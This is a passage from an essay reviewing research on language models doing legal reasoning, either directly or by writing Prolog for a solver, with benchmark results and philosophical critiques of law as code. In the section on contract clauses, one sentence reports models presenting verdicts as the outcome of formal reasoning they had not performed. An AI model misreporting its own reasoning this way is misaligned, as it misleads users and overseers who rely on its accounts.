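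Gann and Gertz ran the system on 8,276 test questions. They hid each user's circumstances and had a second model play the user. With a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, the system answered 61.1% correctly. The same model scored 42.8% when it wrote its own follow-up questions and answered without Prolog. But when given the right passage and everything known about the user at the start, it scored 64.1% without Prolog, and GPT-5 mini scored 69.9%.

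The program helped mainly by detecting missing facts. It identified 61% of the questions that nobody could answer from the available information, compared with 19% for the version that wrote its own follow-ups and 23% for the same model with full information. But it also wrongly classified nearly a third of the questions whose answer was "yes" as unanswerable.

Only 2.2% of the runs failed because of invalid Prolog, but valid Prolog can still overstate the law. According to one passage, readers who meet two conditions "may be able to claim" married couple's allowance. The module for that passage defines anyone who meets them as `eligible_for_married_couples_allowance`. The test question was "Could I claim married couple's allowance?", so "yes" counted as correct and the overstatement did not affect the score.

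### Insurance rules with and without guidance

A model can write usable rules more easily if an expert first lists the facts the rules will need. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, tested this on a simplified hospital insurance policy and nine yes-or-no questions about claims. In direct answering, a model read the policy and decided each claim itself. In unguided encoding, it translated the policy into Prolog and then turned each claim into a query. In guided encoding, it also received a list of the facts that any claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospital stay, and used them to write the rules.

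| Model | Direct | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| OpenAI o1 (preview version for direct and unguided) | 88% | 89% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |

Six of the seven models did worse with unguided encoding than without Prolog. Four models outside the table fell from 78% to between 41% and 73%. Their programs often failed to run. When that happened, Kant and colleagues worked out by hand what the code implied, so the scores depend partly on human reading. Other programs encoded the wrong rule. The policy excludes claims that arise from certain activities, such as firefighting, and it separately excludes claimants aged 80 or over. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a rule that excluded a claim only if both conditions were met.

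The guided scores are high, but the guided test was easier. Its nine claims were already in Prolog, so the models did not have to extract any facts. The list of facts also gave them the policy's distinctions, and finding those is a large part of encoding a policy.

Kant and colleagues then tested the models on two infertility coverages from Stanford's student health plan, which are longer and more complicated. With guidance, o1's programs averaged 95% on one and 87% on the other, while the other three models scored between 37% and 72%. o1, the stronger reasoning model, clearly wrote better rules, but without direct answers to the same questions for comparison, we can't tell whether Prolog helped.

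### A traffic rule in four stages

Legal rules leave much unstated, and a model may encode them better if it first spells out their implicit assumptions. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), including Satoh, the creator of PROLEG, tried this in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*. They used GPT-4.1 on twenty rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions on the road traffic code. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) points out that in earlier work on traffic rules, people had to rephrase the rules substantially by hand before a model could encode them.

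One of the twenty rules forbids drivers to overtake in the oncoming lane on a road with a solid white line. The model works through four stages in response to a single prompt.

1. The model picks out who acts (a driver), the action (overtaking), the means (using the oncoming lane), the condition (a solid white line) and the kind of rule (a prohibition). It also lists unstated facts, such as that the line separates traffic travelling in opposite directions.
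2. It describes the scene in ordinary language. A driver is behind a slower vehicle and would have to cross the line to get past.
3. It turns the scene into Prolog, using a list of 60 existing terms where they fit.
4. It sets out the original rule, the scene, the code and a short explanation together, so that a person can compare them.

With two conditions removed and simpler variable names, the code for this rule is:

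```
prohibited(overtake(Driver, Car)) :-
    driving_on(Driver, Lane),
    oncoming_lane(Other, Lane),
    separated_by_line(Lane, Line, Other),
    solid_white(Line),
    do_by(overtake(Driver, Car), use_lane(Driver, Other)).
```

The last condition limits the ban to overtaking in the oncoming lane. Without it, the program would forbid all overtaking on such roads, even though another of the twenty rules allows drivers to overtake if they stay off the line and keep enough distance from others.

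Human assessors accepted 15 of the 20 translations. When GPT-4.1 received 19 worked examples and no stages, they accepted 12, or 11 if the rules had first been put into a simplified, more regular English. The lead of 15 over 12 is weak evidence that the stages help, because the two methods had different outcomes on only five rules. The staged method did better on four of them, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. It is also hard to compare these scores with those of Kant and colleagues. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of such translation, warns that comparisons across papers are unreliable because the field has no standard method of evaluation.

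The remaining mistakes concern meaning. One rule forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line, and none of the three methods connected the narrow lane with the ban. The model also tended to turn vague phrases into terms such as `safe_distance` without specifying what distance is safe, so whoever supplies the facts has to answer that legal question.

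### What a repair loop can fix

A computer can detect some of these failures automatically. In a repair loop, the system runs the model's program and, if the solver reports an error, sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected version. It repeats this until the program runs or it reaches a limit.

Kant and colleagues suggested such a loop for future work, and their results include errors well suited to it. DeepSeek-R1 left a parenthesis open in one program, and o3-mini left the ending `_in_claim` off the name of a rule it referred to. Prolog can detect both errors, and its error messages give the model a place to start.

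In the same study, GPT-4o made a mistake that the solver would not report as an error. One infertility coverage requires women aged 39 or over to have had a hormone test in the past six months, and GPT-4o left that requirement out. The tenancy program would also run without the exception for unpaid rent, but it would then encode a different statute, under which Ben must return the deposit even if Ana owes him rent.

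Some automatic checks go slightly beyond syntax. DACL's checker rejects overlapping price brackets and sends the model an error message. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes training legal AI with the help of formally checked rules, adds tests to check that every input leads to a defined result and that no two rules conflict. The proposal rightly does not assume that the translation is correct, since a program could pass all these tests with a surcharge of 12% where the contract has 22%. Sójka and Kowalczyk report that their invented test cases catch most remaining errors of meaning, but they give no figures. A model may also misread a clause in the same way when it writes the rule and the test.

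A loop can reliably correct errors of meaning only where somebody already knows the right answers. Han and colleagues took theirs from returns completed by OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. Whenever the generated program put a different number in a box, the model rewrote the function for that box. They then tested the programs on separate returns prepared by accountants. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6's first translation was right on 95% of these returns and its repaired one on 100%. When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, using web search, it got 66% right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right that way, but only 52.5% with its first translation, which repair raised to 85%.

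These are strong results from current models, but they have limits. The percentages are consistent with 50 returns for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same returns. The returns used for repair reached only 44% of the branches in the forms' logic, and the test returns reached 73%, so even a score of 100% would leave more than a quarter of the branches untested. Han and colleagues also chose tax forms because their instructions need much less interpretation than statutes do. A new statute, such as a tenancy act, also comes without a set of correctly decided cases that could be used for repair.

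### The comparison with mathematics

The most striking evidence that models can write formal text on a large scale comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that dozens of Claude agents had written a complete Lean proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Given these results, the length of a tax code is a poor reason to think that nobody will ever encode it, and the cost of encoding will probably keep falling.

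The proofs are a weaker guide to whether encoded law will be accurate. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a reader doesn't have to check the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat proof. If the agents misstated one of them, either a later step would fail or the final theorem would follow anyway. Only the final statement, with the definitions it uses, has to match what mathematicians mean by it. Anthropic used a program to confirm that this statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. The checking can also expose faults in the source. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument and took another route to avoid it.

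An encoded statute has no final theorem of this kind. A solver accepts its rules as axioms, without checking them, so if a model encodes "or" as "and", no later step fails. There is also no official formal version of section 12 that a program could compare with the model's. A person who knows how courts read the text has to compare each rule with it.

Builders can compare several translations with one another instead. *Closing the Loop* cites work outside law that reached 99% soundness by cross-checking redundant translations. Legal texts leave more room for disagreement. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten provisions of EU law. About half of the pairs of encodings that they could usefully compare would decide at least some cases differently. A reviewer can use such differences to decide what to check, but models can also make the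 same mistake.

Han and colleagues came closest to the mathematicians' kind of check because they had a reference program for tax forms. They randomly chose 50 boxes from the program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. For each box, an AI agent tried either to prove that the model's function and the reference function always give the same result or to find an input on which they differ. It proved 43 equivalent. Opus had made mistakes in six of the other seven. In the last one, the reference program was wrong because it gave qualifying widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the tax instructions specify $200,000. The proof attempt showed only that the two programs differed, so people had to read the instructions to find out which was right.

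## The case for letting the model apply the statute itself

Direct answering avoids the risk of a faulty translation, because the model works from section 12 and Ana's letter as they stand.

A direct-answering system doesn't need an encoded statute, so it can apply a law on the day a legislature passes it, or the law of a state that nobody has paid to encode. The model also has every detail of the case, whereas a program has only the extracted facts. The model can consider a tenant's rent stabilisation, which LogicLease had no slot for, and can reread the tenant's letter at any point in its reasoning.

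Language models also have background knowledge that a formal program lacks. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a confidentiality agreement that covers all information, "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would assume that this includes information shared in conversation. A solver cannot conclude this until somebody adds a rule that speaking is a way of disclosing information. Legal texts depend on a great many everyday facts like this one, and nobody has written them all down.

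In the same study, five models translated contract clauses into logical formulas, and then either Z3 or the model itself decided what followed from them. Every model scored higher than Z3 did on the same formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83.0%, compared with 74.5% for Z3. Many formulas were incomplete, and a model can fill a gap that stops a solver. But this only partly supports direct answering. When Claude read the original text without writing formulas, it got 63.1% right, often because it supplied assumptions that the strict labels did not allow. Models also sometimes presented a verdict as the result of formal reasoning they had not carried out.

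Direct answering gains the most from better models. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested it on SARA's tax calculations. GPT-4o got 10% right, GPT-4.1 42% and GPT-5 80%. When the same models only wrote facts for a hand-written Prolog program, they scored 82%, 81% and 83%. Using the program therefore raised GPT-4o's score by 72 points but GPT-5's by only 3. If this trend continues, a team could spend years encoding a tax code and build a system no more accurate than a newer model reading the text.

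Much of the improvement depends on letting the model reason before it answers. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, asked six models for a single number on 91 of SARA's tax cases. The four that reason step by step by default came within 10% of the correct tax on 89% to 97% of the cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without such reasoning, came that close on only 30% and 18%. But GPT-5.2 got 73% of the calculations exactly right when Kordjamshidi and colleagues ran it at medium reasoning effort and let it explain its answer. The 10% margin is generous, since it allows a $2,000 error on a $20,000 bill, but the four reasoning models were still within 1% on 81% to 90% of the cases.

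### Going element by element

Law students learn to break a rule into its elements and test each one against the facts. A structured prompt makes a model do the same. In Ana's case, the model would check whether she paid a deposit, whether the tenancy has ended and whether she owes rent before concluding whether Ben must pay.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, tried this on hearsay, which US law defines as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. In one test case, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. The model has to settle each element:

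1. Nodding in reply to a question counts as a statement.
2. Martin nodded at the scene, so he made the statement out of court.
3. The nod asserts that Martin punched James.
4. The evidence is offered to prove exactly that, so it meets the definition of hearsay.

OpenAI's o1 classified 79% of the test cases correctly after seeing a few examples, and 84% when a single prompt took it through the elements of hearsay. It reached 94% when it answered in separate steps and a solver combined the results. But the single structured prompt improved only two of the six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 80% to 72% because it found hearsay in too many cases.

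A structured prompt did even worse on contracts, lowering the accuracy of all five models tested by Wang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 63.1% to 53.2%. With this prompt, which also told the models to spell out legal assumptions, all five claimed more often that a statement followed from a contract when the contract left it open. Breaking a rule into elements does not help every model or task, so a builder has to test it on the task in question.

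These prompts rely on the model to follow the steps. *IMPROMPT* (Wu, Yang and Murali, 2026) instead uses an ordinary program to select each question, while the model makes each legal judgement. Its example concerns fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works. The program first prompts the model to judge whether the new work is highly transformative, and accepts only "true" or "false". If the answer is "true", the next question is about the commercial impact on the copyright holder. If it is "false", the next question is whether the work is clearly parody or critique.

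In July 2026, Wu and colleagues reported results on SARA's 276 yes-or-no questions. They compared three methods: a plain prompt containing the statute and the case, their own program put into a single prompt, and the same program run step by step.

| Model | Plain prompt | Program in one prompt | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 49.3% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
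| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 52.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |

The step-by-step version scored highest with every model, but the scores are low. If half the correct answers are "yes", random guessing would get between 122 and 154 of the 276 questions right about 95% of the time. The plain prompt's majority vote got 146 right, which is no better than guessing. The step-by-step vote got 163, so the models extracted something from the statute, though far too little for legal use. All three models are small, so the results cannot show whether a frontier model would benefit.

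The method also loses the main advantage of direct answering, which is that nobody has to encode the statute. Running SARA step by step required 114 functions that follow the structure of the nine tax sections. Functions like these are easier to write than Prolog because they can include plain-English questions, such as whether a work is transformative, but a programmer can still leave out a condition.

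A simpler approach is to have the model check the facts before it applies the law. In some of the 2026 tax cases, Sadowski and Chudziak added a sentence that contradicted another, for instance that a couple filed jointly in a case that already described them as filing separately. The four reasoning models ignored the conflict and gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time. When asked in a separate prompt only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

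### Yes-or-no questions and tax bills

The most thorough comparison of direct answering with Prolog is the one by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, published in May 2026. They tested twelve models on both parts of SARA. For direct answers, each model received the text of the statutes and the case, along with an instruction to rely on that text even where it differed from real law. On the Prolog side, the model turned the case into facts, and a solver applied SARA's hand-written rules. These are the results for seven of the models:

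| Model | Yes/no, direct | Yes/no, Prolog | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.7% | 85.7% | 72.9% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 83.5% | 41.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 82.3% |

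All twelve models did better on the yes-or-no questions when they answered directly and better on the tax calculations when they used Prolog. The size of the advantage varied a lot. The tax percentages are consistent with a test of 96 questions, which would mean that Gemini 3 Pro got six more answers right with Prolog and GPT-5.1 only one more.

Prolog's losses on the yes-or-no questions come mostly from the 172 conceptual ones, such as whether one person counts as another's dependent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on these when it answered directly and 80% with Prolog. On the other questions, about 100 that involve amounts, it scored 99% directly and 98% with Prolog. With Prolog, all twelve models scored between 76% and 81% on the conceptual questions, and GPT-5 wrote facts that led to the right answer only slightly more often than Llama 3.1 did. The bottleneck is therefore probably translating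 the facts into a fixed vocabulary, which a more capable model does not remove.

### Recognising the test

SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Kordjamshidi and colleagues measured contamination with a multiple-choice quiz in which the model picks out the exact wording of a SARA case.

The first version of the quiz contained no original text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote four near-copies of each case by swapping a word or two, such as "additional" for "other". The fifth option, "none of the provided options", was always correct. A model's answers showed which positions it tended to avoid. In the next version, the original case replaced a near-copy in one of those positions, so that the model could not find it merely by favouring a letter.

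The contamination score corrects for the remaining luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model picked the original, and pₑ is how often it had chosen that position when the original was absent. Suppose a model chose option B 10% of the time in the first quiz and picked the original there 70% of the time in the second. Its score is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 67%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report the lowest and highest score across the positions that each model avoided.

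The scores range from 24.5%–29% for GPT-4o to 90.5%–92% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 scored 31%–37%, GPT-5.1 47%–57% and GPT-5.2, at medium effort, 67%–73%. A high score is good evidence that a model was trained on the text, but not that it memorized the answer. A strong model might also score well by detecting slightly unnatural wording in the near-copies, although the instructions for writing them were meant to prevent this.

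Models with higher contamination scores generally did better on the yes-or-no questions when they answered directly, but the link was weak when they used Prolog. Newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen SARA, so the pattern does not prove that memory produced the higher scores, as Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge. The pattern also has exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35%–44% for contamination and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%–82%, but their direct scores on the yes-or-no questions differed by only about one point.

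### Changing the rules and the cases

A better check is to change the test so that a remembered answer is wrong. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 alter numbers and dates in the statutes, in both the text and the Prolog rules, and then checked the new rules by hand. In other versions, they changed the numbers in the cases by up to 30%. They got the new answers by running the matching Prolog programs.

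On the yes-or-no questions about amounts, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85% when either the rules or the cases changed, and to 73% when both did. The Prolog version stayed at 95% throughout. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and several other models when both changed.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 73% | 95% | 95% |
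| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 82% | 96% | 97% |
| o1 | 98% | 84% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 81% | 90% | 87% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates direct scores and that solvers make legal reasoning more robust. The drop in scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and the steady scores for the less contaminated GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o fit this view.

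But part of Prolog's stability comes from the test's design. When only the rules changed, the model on the Prolog side received the same cases and had to write the same facts as before, and the new rules were already in the program. The experiment therefore compares models that had to apply unfamiliar rules with a program that somebody had already updated correctly. When a legislature changes a threshold, somebody has to update the program first, whereas a model that applies the statute directly needs only the new text.

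The results on the altered yes-or-no questions are also odd. Llama 3.1 scored 81% on them, well above GPT-5. But when both models had to calculate the tax under the same altered rules, also with altered cases, Llama got 9% right and GPT-5 got 74%. GPT-5 had scored 80% on the original calculations, so its score fell only six points, compared with 25 on the yes-or-no questions. If GPT-5's main problem were an inability to apply new rules, its calculation score should have fallen at least as much.

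One possible cause is a mismatch between the altered text and the altered program. The answer key comes from the program, so wherever the two differ, a model that applied the text correctly would lose marks while the Prolog version would not. The manual check was meant to rule this out. The new questions may also be harder, because their false amounts differ from the true ones by only 1% to 5%. That could explain why the strong models' scores fell, but not why weaker models outscored them. Someone would have to go through the questions GPT-5 got wrong to find the reason.

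The tax calculations are more convincing evidence, since a model can hardly guess an exact amount. When both rules and cases changed, average accuracy across the twelve models fell from 58% to 50% for direct answering and from 83% to 80% for Prolog. Prolog was still more accurate, but when o4-mini wrote the facts, its accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, almost as large a drop as when o4-mini answered directly.

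Rewording the questions made little difference to either method. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased the conceptual questions without changing their meaning, GPT-5 still scored 90% when answering directly, and the other models' scores changed by no more than six points. The models do not seem to depend on the exact phrasing of a case, whatever they may remember of it.

### Long chains of rules

GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have since succeeded the models in that comparison, and results from the second half of 2026 are mixed on whether a stronger model can do without a solver. Tax returns remain difficult. Han and colleagues found in October that GPT-6, working without web search or a program, got only 38% of returns entirely right, although it filled in 83% of the cells correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% of returns entirely right.

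These figures may understate what the models can do. Han and colleagues describe the direct method as working from the tax instructions, but the form-filling prompt they print contains only the partly completed form, while their program-writing prompt includes the instructions. Even when GPT-6 could search the web for the missing guidance, though, it did much worse than the programs it wrote.

The more steps a calculation has, the more likely it is that a mistake will spoil the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 30-step chain without a mistake only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). Some cells in the tax forms depend on chains of that length. In the same study, GPT-5.5's wrong answers came mostly from the longer chains.

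*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) isolated this problem by giving models a Prolog program as text and asking whether a query was provable. The models therefore had to do the deduction that a Prolog engine would normally do. A simple example is an access policy under which an employee may use a system if they have had security training and have approval. Approval requires verification, verification requires a background check, and a background check requires a confirmed identity, so the chain has a depth of four. The test contains 2,400 problems with depths of up to 22, and half of the queries are provable.

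Every model did well on short chains, but most were close to guessing beyond a depth of 10. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to a depth of 16 but got only 67% of problems right at 20. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 until a depth of about 12 and was near chance at 22. SWI-Prolog, a widely used Prolog engine, solved even the largest problems in about half a second.

Most of the errors were wrong answers of "unprovable", which several models gave more often as the chains grew. At a depth of 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries on the grounds that support was missing, though the program contained it. A benefits office that used such a model would tend to turn away people who qualified through a long series of conditions.

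Deeper problems also came with much longer programs, from a median of 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested queries of different depths on the same programs of about 2,600 tokens. Four open models averaged 86% on queries that needed only a matching fact and 68% on queries of depth 10. With short programs, the same models had answered 99% of the matching-fact queries correctly. So both a longer program and a longer chain of reasoning make errors more likely.

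How far these results apply to law depends on how many steps legal reasoning takes. Ana's case takes two, and a strong model should have no trouble with it. At a depth of 22, the proof in a typical program uses all of its roughly 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and few disputes are that large. The programs also leave out negation, so they contain none of the exceptions that make many statutes hard. The models date from spring 2026, and most could write no more than 64,000 tokens per answer, so a newer model with more room to reason might do better.

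### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would need a statute that no model has seen, such as an invented tax act with its own rules. One side would be a model that applies the statute directly, with as much time to reason as it can use. The other would be a logic program that a model writes from the same text, so that translation errors count too. The questions should take from two to 30 steps of reasoning. Halfway through, the experimenters should amend several sections and give both sides only the amended text.

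Lawyers should work out the correct answers from the statute without using either system, because a program can put errors into the answer key. In November, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examined the tax part of RuleArena, another test of rule-following. The reference program had wrongly let one line of the tax form fall below zero. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers, enough to move a system's score by up to nine points. By comparison, Prolog led Gemini 3 Pro by only about six points on SARA's tax calculations.

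If a model applying the statute itself made more errors as the chain of steps grew longer, while the program's error rate stayed level, even a strong model would need a solver for long calculations. If the model instead answered 299 of the 30-step questions without a mistake, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 1%. A solver could then improve accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the remaining reason to use one would be its guarantee that it never skips a condition.

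## The case that legal judgment does not divide into facts and rules

A solver checks every condition, but someone still has to decide whether the case meets each one. That decision is often most of the legal work. If David, the tenant in the LogicLease example, had written only that his back was too bad to move, the model would have had to decide before the program started whether a bad back counts as a disability under New York's housing rules, which is a question of law.

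Critics of legal logic programming think that most disputes are like this. "Good faith", "reasonable notice" and "duress" look like facts when they appear as Prolog terms, but each is a legal conclusion that a lawyer draws from facts. If the critics are right, a model that only extracts facts for a logic program still does legal reasoning during extraction, where it leaves no proof trace.

### A case that depends on one word

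The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why such terms cause trouble. A general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", a property of legal language that Hart called open texture. His example, which *Closing the Loop* also uses, is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, a toy car or a tank on display as a war memorial. Hart argued that a judge has to exercise discretion in cases that fall in the penumbra.

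Suppose that Ana's tenancy statute also had a section 12(3), under which the landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant left without giving reasonable notice. In Prolog:

```
:- dynamic reasonable_notice/2.

% Section 12(3)
may_keep(Landlord, Tenant) :-
    tenancy_ended(Tenant, Landlord),
    \+ reasonable_notice(Tenant, Landlord).
```

Ana owes no rent. She texted Ben 18 days before she left, but he was travelling and read the message a week later. If the model extracts `reasonable_notice(ana, ben).`, the program concludes that Ben must return $900, but without that line the same query returns `false`. Both results follow from the rules, and the whole dispute is about whether the line belongs in the program. Under negation as failure, omitting the line out of uncertainty has the same effect as deciding for Ben.

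A programmer could avoid the vague term by having the model extract the number of days and adding a rule that 14 days is enough. The facts would then be easy to extract, but the statute doesn't mention 14 days, so the programmer would have made up a legal rule. Getting a definite answer requires either the model to decide what is reasonable in each case or a programmer to decide it in advance for all cases.

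### Three critics of law as code

Philip Leith was a computer scientist before he joined the law school at Queen's University Belfast. In 1986 he attacked the work of Robert Kowalski's group at Imperial College London, which had encoded the British Nationality Act in a program. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010) restates his case. It argues that lawyers of the time welcomed such programs because law schools had taught them Hart's view that most law is settled and only marginal cases are in doubt. Leith rejects that view and sees law as a contest in which each side develops its position against the other's. Where money is at stake, he argues, the parties will dispute the meaning of the law as well as the evidence. He finds it ludicrous to imagine opponents presenting a judge with printouts from rival expert systems.

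His evidence comes from interviews with barristers. One, who worked on alcohol licensing, said that courts had defined every word of the statute but that the parties still fought over every tiny point. Another said that almost every case depended on the judge. Barristers also worried more about facts than rules, since a clever argument is of little use if the client is lying.

Barristers mostly see disputes that the parties could not settle themselves, so these interviews are poor evidence about how often the law is clear. Leith's point about facts is stronger, and it applies to systems that extract facts with a language model. Ana's letter gives only her side. Ben might say that she never sent the message, but a model that turns her letter into Prolog facts treats everything she wrote as established.

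In *Code-Driven Law*, Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) is more concerned with how rules apply over time. Before a program can run, somebody has to decide exactly what each term covers. Written law can leave that decision until a case arises, when the parties can argue about it and an independent court can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw. With code, making, interpreting and applying the law happen in one step, which Hildebrandt describes as freezing the future. Programmers can add rules for new circumstances, but there will always be others that the rules don't cover. For example, a 14-day notice rule with an exception for floods would still be unfair to a tenant escaping a gas leak. Hildebrandt therefore considers ambiguity in legal language useful, because it lets people contest how an official reads a rule.

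Laurence Diver, who worked on Hildebrandt's research project COHUBICOL, applies similar arguments to governments that publish their rules as code. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, he argues that a lawyer can present an argument as a rule, some facts and a conclusion that follows from them only after interpreting the rule and working out how it bears on the situation. A program starts in that form, so its programmers have done much of the reasoning before there is a case. Their code is one interpretation of the statute, but users may mistake it for the law itself. The code also gives programmers a power that constitutionally belongs to the courts.

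Diver's example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the benefit's software had misread parts of the legislation and gave officials no way to accept some claims early when fairness called for it. The charity also found that careful design could have avoided some of these problems, so putting rules into code does not inevitably cause all of them.

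Hildebrandt and Diver were writing about programs that fix the meaning of a term in advance. If a language model instead decides separately for each tenant whether notice was reasonable, the meaning of "reasonable" is left open, and the model may hold two tenants to different standards. The program's list of conditions is still fixed, though. If Ana left early because the heating had failed and the program has no term for that, her reason can affect the result only if the model considers it when deciding whether her notice was reasonable.

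### Leaving the vague term to the user

The Imperial College group knew that the Nationality Act contained vague phrases, such as "having reasonable excuse". In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) assumed that every vague condition held and stated the assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They stressed that they were applying rules mechanically and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning, a much smaller claim than the one Leith attacked.

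In Ana's case, such a program would print "Ben must return $900 if Ana gave reasonable notice". That is accurate, and neither the model nor a programmer has added any law of their own. But it is of limited use to a tenant without a lawyer who wanted to know whether 18 days' notice was enough.

The method worked fairly well for the Nationality Act because the vague phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail. Most questions of citizenship depend on dates, places and parents. The Act was also so new when Sergot and colleagues first encoded it in 1983 that no court decisions had complicated it. Rules of thumb drawn from past cases could have made the vague terms more concrete, though without covering every case. The group left out such rules to keep the program simple.

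### Exceptions and precedents

A defeasible rule holds unless an exception overrides it. Prolog's "cannot prove" conditions and PROLEG's separate list of exceptions are both ways to write such rules. Defeasible rules partly answer Hildebrandt's objection, since when a court recognises a new exception, a programmer can add it without rewriting the general rule. But someone still has to decide whether the exception applies. If a court excuses short notice "in an emergency", for example, someone has to decide whether broken heating is an emergency.

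The philosopher John Horty uses the idea of overriding to explain how vague words themselves become more definite. In his theory, past decisions rank the reasons for and against applying a word. *Closing the Loop* illustrates this with Hart's park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that this outweighs its recreational use. Three later cases would come out as follows:

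- A motorised scooter that is just as dangerous is also used for recreation. The moped decision has already ranked those two reasons, so the court must call it a vehicle.
- A child's tricycle is recreational and slow. No reason supports the ban, so the court may not apply it.
- An ambulance raises a new reason, its emergency function. No earlier decision has ranked that reason, so the court may decide either way, and its choice will bind later courts.

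As decisions accumulate, fewer cases remain open, and a program could in principle store the ranking. But somebody still has to judge whether the scooter is as dangerous as the moped, so part of the vagueness is now in "dangerous" instead of "vehicle". Settled meanings can also change. In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, a US court of appeals relied on an earlier decision about a similar platform to hold that a dredge was not a vessel. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2005, and a program that had stored the earlier ranking would have been wrong.

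### Reporting a conflict or a gap

*Closing the Loop* proposes a formal language, λ_law, that would replace Prolog's ambiguous `false` with more specific results. λ_law extends Catala, an existing programming language for statutes, in which each general rule has a condition, a result and a list of exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

1. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result.
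2. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict.
3. If none applies and the general rule's condition is true, it returns the general result.
4. If none applies and the condition is false, it reports a gap.

Suppose the tenancy statute lets Ben keep the deposit when Ana owes rent, but also entitles her to a full refund when the flat is unfit to live in, without stating which provision takes priority. If she owes rent on an unfit flat, both exceptions apply and λ_law reports a conflict. In Prolog, the rule on unpaid rent could block the refund without revealing that the statute contradicts itself. If the tenancy is still running and neither exception applies, λ_law reports a gap, because the statute has no rule for that situation.

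This is an improvement, but it detects only uncertainty that comes from how rules fit together. A vague word causes neither a conflict nor a gap. Once the model has entered "true" for reasonable notice, the program returns $900, just as it would in an easy case. To detect vagueness, a builder would also have to let the model answer "unsettled", and the model would have to give that answer in the right cases.

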